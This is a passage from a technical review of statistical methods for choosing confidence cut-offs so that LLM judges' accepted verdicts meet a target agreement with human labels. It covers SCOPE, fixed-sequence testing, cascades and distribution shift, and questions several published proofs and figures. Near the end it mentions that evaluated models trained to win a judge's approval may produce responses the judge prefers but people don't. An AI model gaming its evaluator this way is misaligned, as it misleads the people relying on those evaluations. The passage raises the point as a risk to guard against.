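| Target agreement | Accepted items needed with no disagreements (δ = 0.10) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11 |
| 85% | 15 |
| 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 45 |
| 99% | 230 |

One disagreement raises the number of items needed for a 90% target from 22 to 38, and two raise it to 52. With no errors, SCOPE needs only 10 items for a 90% target and 20 for a 95% target, because its condition reduces to n ≥ 1 ÷ α, where α is 1 minus the target.

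Only accepted items count towards this number, so the user needs to label more pairs than that. If a cut-off accepts 5% of pairs, the user has to label 440 pairs to get 22 accepted items on average.

The minimum also affects where the search can begin. The rule as Jung and colleagues write it requires every cut-off above the chosen one to pass too. But a cut-off so high that it accepts fewer than 22 calibration items can never pass, so a search that starts there fails at once. Their example of a starting value is 0.999. A user can safely choose a starting value from the scores of a separate batch of unlabelled pairs, since those scores contain no information about agreement.

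A cascade of judges needs more labels. Jung and colleagues choose the first judge's cut-off on the whole calibration set, then the second judge's on the items the first one rejected, and so on. They divide δ by the number of judges so that the total chance of a bad cut-off stays within δ. With three judges and a 90% target, each judge needs at least 33 accepted items with no errors.

### A gap in the average guarantee

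A simple case contradicts Badshah and colleagues' theorem that SCOPE keeps average disagreement at or below α whenever the calibration and new items are exchangeable. Items are exchangeable when their order carries no information.

Suppose the limit on disagreement with humans among accepted verdicts is 10%, and a judge gives every verdict the same score and disagrees with humans 12% of the time. With 100 calibration items, SCOPE accepts every verdict if the judge disagrees with humans on at most 9 of them, and otherwise accepts none. About 23% of calibration sets meet this condition, and when one does, the disagreement rate among accepted new verdicts is still 12%, above the limit.

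One step in the proof wrongly treats the new item as interchangeable with the calibration items even after the cut-off has been chosen. The cut-off was fitted only to the calibration items, so it tends to look better on them than on the new item.

In the same case, the binomial test would accept the verdicts only if at most 5 were wrong. That happens for about 1.5% of calibration sets, well within the permitted 10%.

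The gap matters most when disagreement stays just above α over a wide range of cut-offs, because a calibration set that happens to show less disagreement can then let in many more verdicts. If disagreement falls steadily as the cut-off rises, chance variation in the set changes the cut-off only slightly.

### How well the chosen cut-offs worked

Jung and colleagues compared point estimates with tested cut-offs in the same experiments as heuristic selection.

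| Dataset | Target | Coverage, point estimate (GPT-4-turbo) | Success rate | Coverage, tested cut-offs (cascade) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 57.7% | 47.5% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 60.9% | 54.4% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.9% | 56.5% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

The point estimate succeeded about half the time. The tested cut-offs succeeded in slightly more than the guaranteed 90% of runs, while heuristic selection never exceeded 42% on these datasets.

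The safety margin may have reduced coverage even though coverage was similar, because a better confidence score could have offset the loss. The tested cut-offs used three judges and the Simulated Annotators score, but the study doesn't name the score behind the point estimates.

When the tested cut-offs missed, they missed by little. According to the data behind a chart in the version that Jung and colleagues submitted for review, the worst of the 1,000 TL;DR runs at a 90% target had 88.6% agreement. The same data show how coverage shrinks as the target rises:

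| Target on TL;DR | Coverage | Average agreement | Lowest agreement in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96.0% | 72.2% | 70.5% |
| 80% | 77.9% | 81.3% | 79.1% |
| 90% | 55.7% | 90.9% | 88.6% |
| 95% | 28.9% | 95.6% | 94.0% |

Tested cut-offs also make weak judges usable, though they abstain more often. On Chatbot Arena, a cascade of Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8×7B and GPT-3.5 reached an 80% agreement target in 90.8% of runs, with 68.3% coverage. It cost about an eighth as much as having GPT-4 judge every pair. A cascade with GPT-4 in place of Mixtral had 77.6% coverage.

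However, these averages are closer to the target than the published procedure should allow. At the reported coverage and mix of judges on TL;DR, the three judges would accept about 79, 79 and 121 of the 500 calibration items. With δ divided by three, the test would allow them 2, 2 and 5 disagreements, or about 3% in total. The rate on new data should be slightly higher, but the reported rate is 9.1%. The experiment probably differed from the description, and the study doesn't give enough detail to tell how.

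SCOPE came just as close to its limit, as it is designed to. With a limit of 10%, its average disagreement was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark. Coverage depended on how good the judge already was:

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
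| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

Badshah and colleagues don't report how often SCOPE kept disagreement within the limit, but nearly half the runs with Llama-3.1-70B probably exceeded it. The model accepted about 543 of the 1,000 MT-Bench test pairs in each run, so chance alone would move disagreement by about a percentage point between runs. The average was only 0.2 points below the limit.

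The comparison between SCOPE and a point estimate, which the paper calls naïve calibration, also changes both the rule for choosing a cut-off and the confidence score. The point estimate used predictive probability, while SCOPE used Bidirectional Preference Entropy. For Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, coverage was 10.2% with the point estimate and 24.6% with SCOPE. The increase must have come from the better score, because any cut-off that meets SCOPE's condition also passes as a point estimate, so the new rule could not have raised coverage.

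SCOPE accepted very few pairs under stricter targets. With a limit of 5%, it covered 1.8% of MT-Bench pairs for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. Coverage of 1.8% corresponds to 18 of the 1,000 calibration items. SCOPE needs at least 20 even with no errors, so it must have accepted nothing in some runs.

### Tested cut-offs that still missed

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* reports much less encouraging results. It applies the same testing procedure to two cascades and three kinds of score, with 500 labels, δ at 0.10 and a target of 85%. Each cell gives the success rate for the cascade that starts with Llama3-8B, then for the one that starts with Mistral-7B.

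| Dataset | Predictive probability | Simulated Annotators | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 86.9% / 64.7% | 90.8% / 72.8% | 94.8% / 82.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.0% / 0.0% | 46.9% / 37.0% | 51.6% / 42.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 87.1% / 72.3% | 90.2% / 74.0% | 92.7% / 77.9% |
| TL;DR | 74.9% / 59.6% | 73.6% / 59.0% | 79.2% / 64.3% |

Only four of the 24 results reach 90%. On HH-RLHF with predictive probability, every run missed the target, even though both cascades accepted more than half the pairs.

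The researchers attribute such failures to scores that don't rise with agreement. They say the guarantee assumes monotonicity, meaning that disagreement tends to increase as the cut-off falls. In a simulation, raising the cut-off lowered agreement more often after they added noise to a perfect score. Their learned score, which ranks verdicts better, had the highest success rate in every row.

The argument for fixed-sequence testing needs only a list of cut-offs fixed in advance and a valid test at each one, so it doesn't depend on monotonicity. If higher scores aren't more reliable, the procedure should lose coverage rather than accept bad verdicts.

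Suppose the list in the opening example had started at 0.99, where the judge accepts 150 items with 12 disagreements. Observed disagreement is 8%, but the upper bound is about 12%, so the test fails and the procedure stops before reaching 0.97, which would have passed. The user accepts no verdicts because the highest scores were slightly less reliable than the next ones, though they also haven't accepted a bad set.

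Monotonicity isn't essential, though the proof that Jung and colleagues published may have led people to believe it is. The proof shows that the upper bound is valid for any single cut-off, then applies the bound to the cut-off that the search selected. That step needs further justification because the search used the labels. Monotonicity would justify it, but so does the argument about the first bad cut-off on the list.

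On HH-RLHF, a lack of monotonicity could therefore explain low coverage, but not high coverage with a 0% success rate. Chance variation in the test set could explain several of the weaker results in the table, but not this one. The guarantee concerns true agreement, while the success rate uses agreement measured on a finite test set, which is sometimes lower. But if true agreement reached 85% in nine runs out of ten, measured agreement should reach 85% in at least about half of those nine, so the success rate should be no lower than roughly 45%.

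One possible cause is how the software handles a failure at the first cut-off. It should then accept nothing, as Badshah and colleagues specify for SCOPE. If it kept the starting value instead, it would accept every verdict above a cut-off it had never tested. Predictive probabilities cluster so close to 1 that a cut-off of 0.999 might still accept more than half the pairs, which would produce this pattern of high coverage and constant failure.

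The paper repeats 0.999 as an example starting value but doesn't state which value the experiments used or what happens when no cut-off passes. Alexkael's README doesn't state either, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

Another possible error is to keep testing after a cut-off fails and take the lowest one that passes anywhere on the list. That would accept bad cut-offs more often than δ permits, but it wouldn't make every run miss the target. For all 1,000 runs to miss, agreement at the chosen cut-off must have been well below 85%, and such a cut-off would rarely pass the test.

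The 0% is weak evidence against tested cut-offs in principle until someone explains it, but it is a good reason to check the software. A user can shuffle the human labels in the calibration set, which makes the scores uninformative and agreement about 50%, and then confirm that the program accepts nothing.

### Choosing among more than two responses

Many evaluations ask a judge to pick the best of several responses. The top score is then harder to interpret because the probability is split among more options. With 20 candidates, if the leading response has a probability of 0.30, the other 19 might have about 0.04 each, or one of them might have 0.28. The top score is the same in both cases, but in the second case the top two responses are nearly tied.

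*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* tested cut-offs on sets of 5, 10 and 20 candidates, using half of about 3,000 labelled items for calibration. With Qwen2.5-72B judging TL;DR, the success rate of an ordinary tested cut-off fell from 82% with 5 candidates to 50% with 20.

The researchers again blame a loss of monotonicity. They measured agreement at 20 cut-offs and calculated the share of pairs in which the higher cut-off gave lower agreement. This share rose from 14% with 5 candidates to 34% with 20. A random order would give about 50%.

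Their solution has two stages. The first finds a shortlist that is likely to contain the response people prefer. For each calibration item, the user notes where the judge ranked the human choice, then takes the smallest k for which at least a share 1−α of these ranks (with a small correction for sample size) are k or better. If k is 3, the shortlist for each new item is the judge's top three.

In the second stage, the judge's choice must lead the rest of the shortlist by a large enough margin. The user finds that margin by fixed-sequence testing, with a limit ε on wrong choices among items whose shortlist contains the human choice. The target for the whole method is (1−ε)(1−α) agreement, or 81% when both limits are 0.10.

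With ten candidates, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people on only 52% of TL;DR items when it never abstained. A one-stage tested cut-off on the judge's margin reached the target of 81% agreement in 72.6% of runs and covered 50% of items. Adding the shortlist raised the success rate to 95.8% and coverage to 64%. The success rate of this two-stage method stayed at 91% or more with 5 to 20 candidates.

The guarantee here relies on monotonicity, meaning that items with larger margins are at least as likely to have a shortlist that contains the human choice. The proof requires this assumption because the shortlist contains the human choice for 90% of all items, but the user needs that rate among the accepted items. The one-stage test doesn't require it because it counts wrong final choices directly.

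That makes the one-stage failures as puzzling as those on HH-RLHF, and some published figures also conflict. For Llama3-8B on Chatbot Arena, average agreement with the simplest one-stage score was 74%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points over the 1,000 runs. With that mean and standard deviation, at most about 13% of runs could be above 81%, yet the reported success rate is 47.6%. The improvement from the shortlist may be real, but the one-stage results are an uncertain baseline.

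### When the new pairs differ from the labelled ones

All these methods assume that the calibration set resembles the pairs the user will later judge. If it doesn't, a cut-off can pass every test and still fall short of the target agreement with humans on those pairs.

In the opening example, 300 labelled items passed the cut-off of 0.97, and the judge disagreed with humans on 20 of them. Suppose 240 of these items were general questions with 8 disagreements (3.3%) and 60 were about programming with 12 (20%). If the accepted verdicts in the new job are half general and half programming, disagreement will be 11.7%, above the limit. The judge is as reliable as before on each kind of question, so the increase comes entirely from the change in the mix.

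A user who knows the new mix can allow for this by calculating disagreement for each kind of question or choosing a separate cut-off for programming. But those 60 items wouldn't be enough to pass a test at 20% disagreement, and a user may not know which differences matter.

Developers often have human labels for existing models and want to judge the output of new ones. To test the effect of this change, Jung and colleagues divided the Chatbot Arena pairs into two sets with no models in common, chose the cut-offs on one set and checked them on the other.

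| Target | Coverage | Average agreement | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100.0% | 73.4% | 100.0% |
| 75% | 91.4% | 75.3% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 72.1% | 80.8% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 55.4% | 85.2% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 31.8% | 90.1% | 90.7% |

The success rate stayed above 90% at every target. Coverage was lower than with ordinary random splits, by about 8 points at the 85% target and 16 at the 90% target.

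The averages raise the same doubt as those on TL;DR. At the 90% target, average agreement was only 0.1 points above the target. With about 800 accepted test pairs, agreement would normally vary by around a percentage point by chance, so only slightly more than half the runs should meet the target. The result is encouraging, but someone should reproduce it before users rely on it.

It was also a mild change, since the questions came from the same website, visitors to that site supplied the labels, and the judges were the same. Moving to a new kind of task can be much harsher, as Qwen2.5-14B's results on JudgeBench showed. Badshah and colleagues say that changes of benchmark or prompt could weaken their guarantee, as could strategic behaviour by the models being evaluated. For example, a model trained to win a judge's approval may produce responses that the judge confidently prefers and people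 don't.

A cut-off is also specific to one model, one prompt and one way of calculating the score, so a provider's update to the model can invalidate it even if the pairs don't change.

The most direct safeguard is to label a random sample of the verdicts that the cut-off accepts in the new job. Because the cut-off is already fixed, the user needs only one binomial test. With 200 labels, a 90% target and δ at 0.10, the cut-off passes if there are at most 14 disagreements. If true agreement is 95%, it will pass about 92% of the time. If true agreement is 92%, it will pass only about 36% of the time, even though it meets the target. A user who expects agreement to be that close to the target therefore needs a larger sample.
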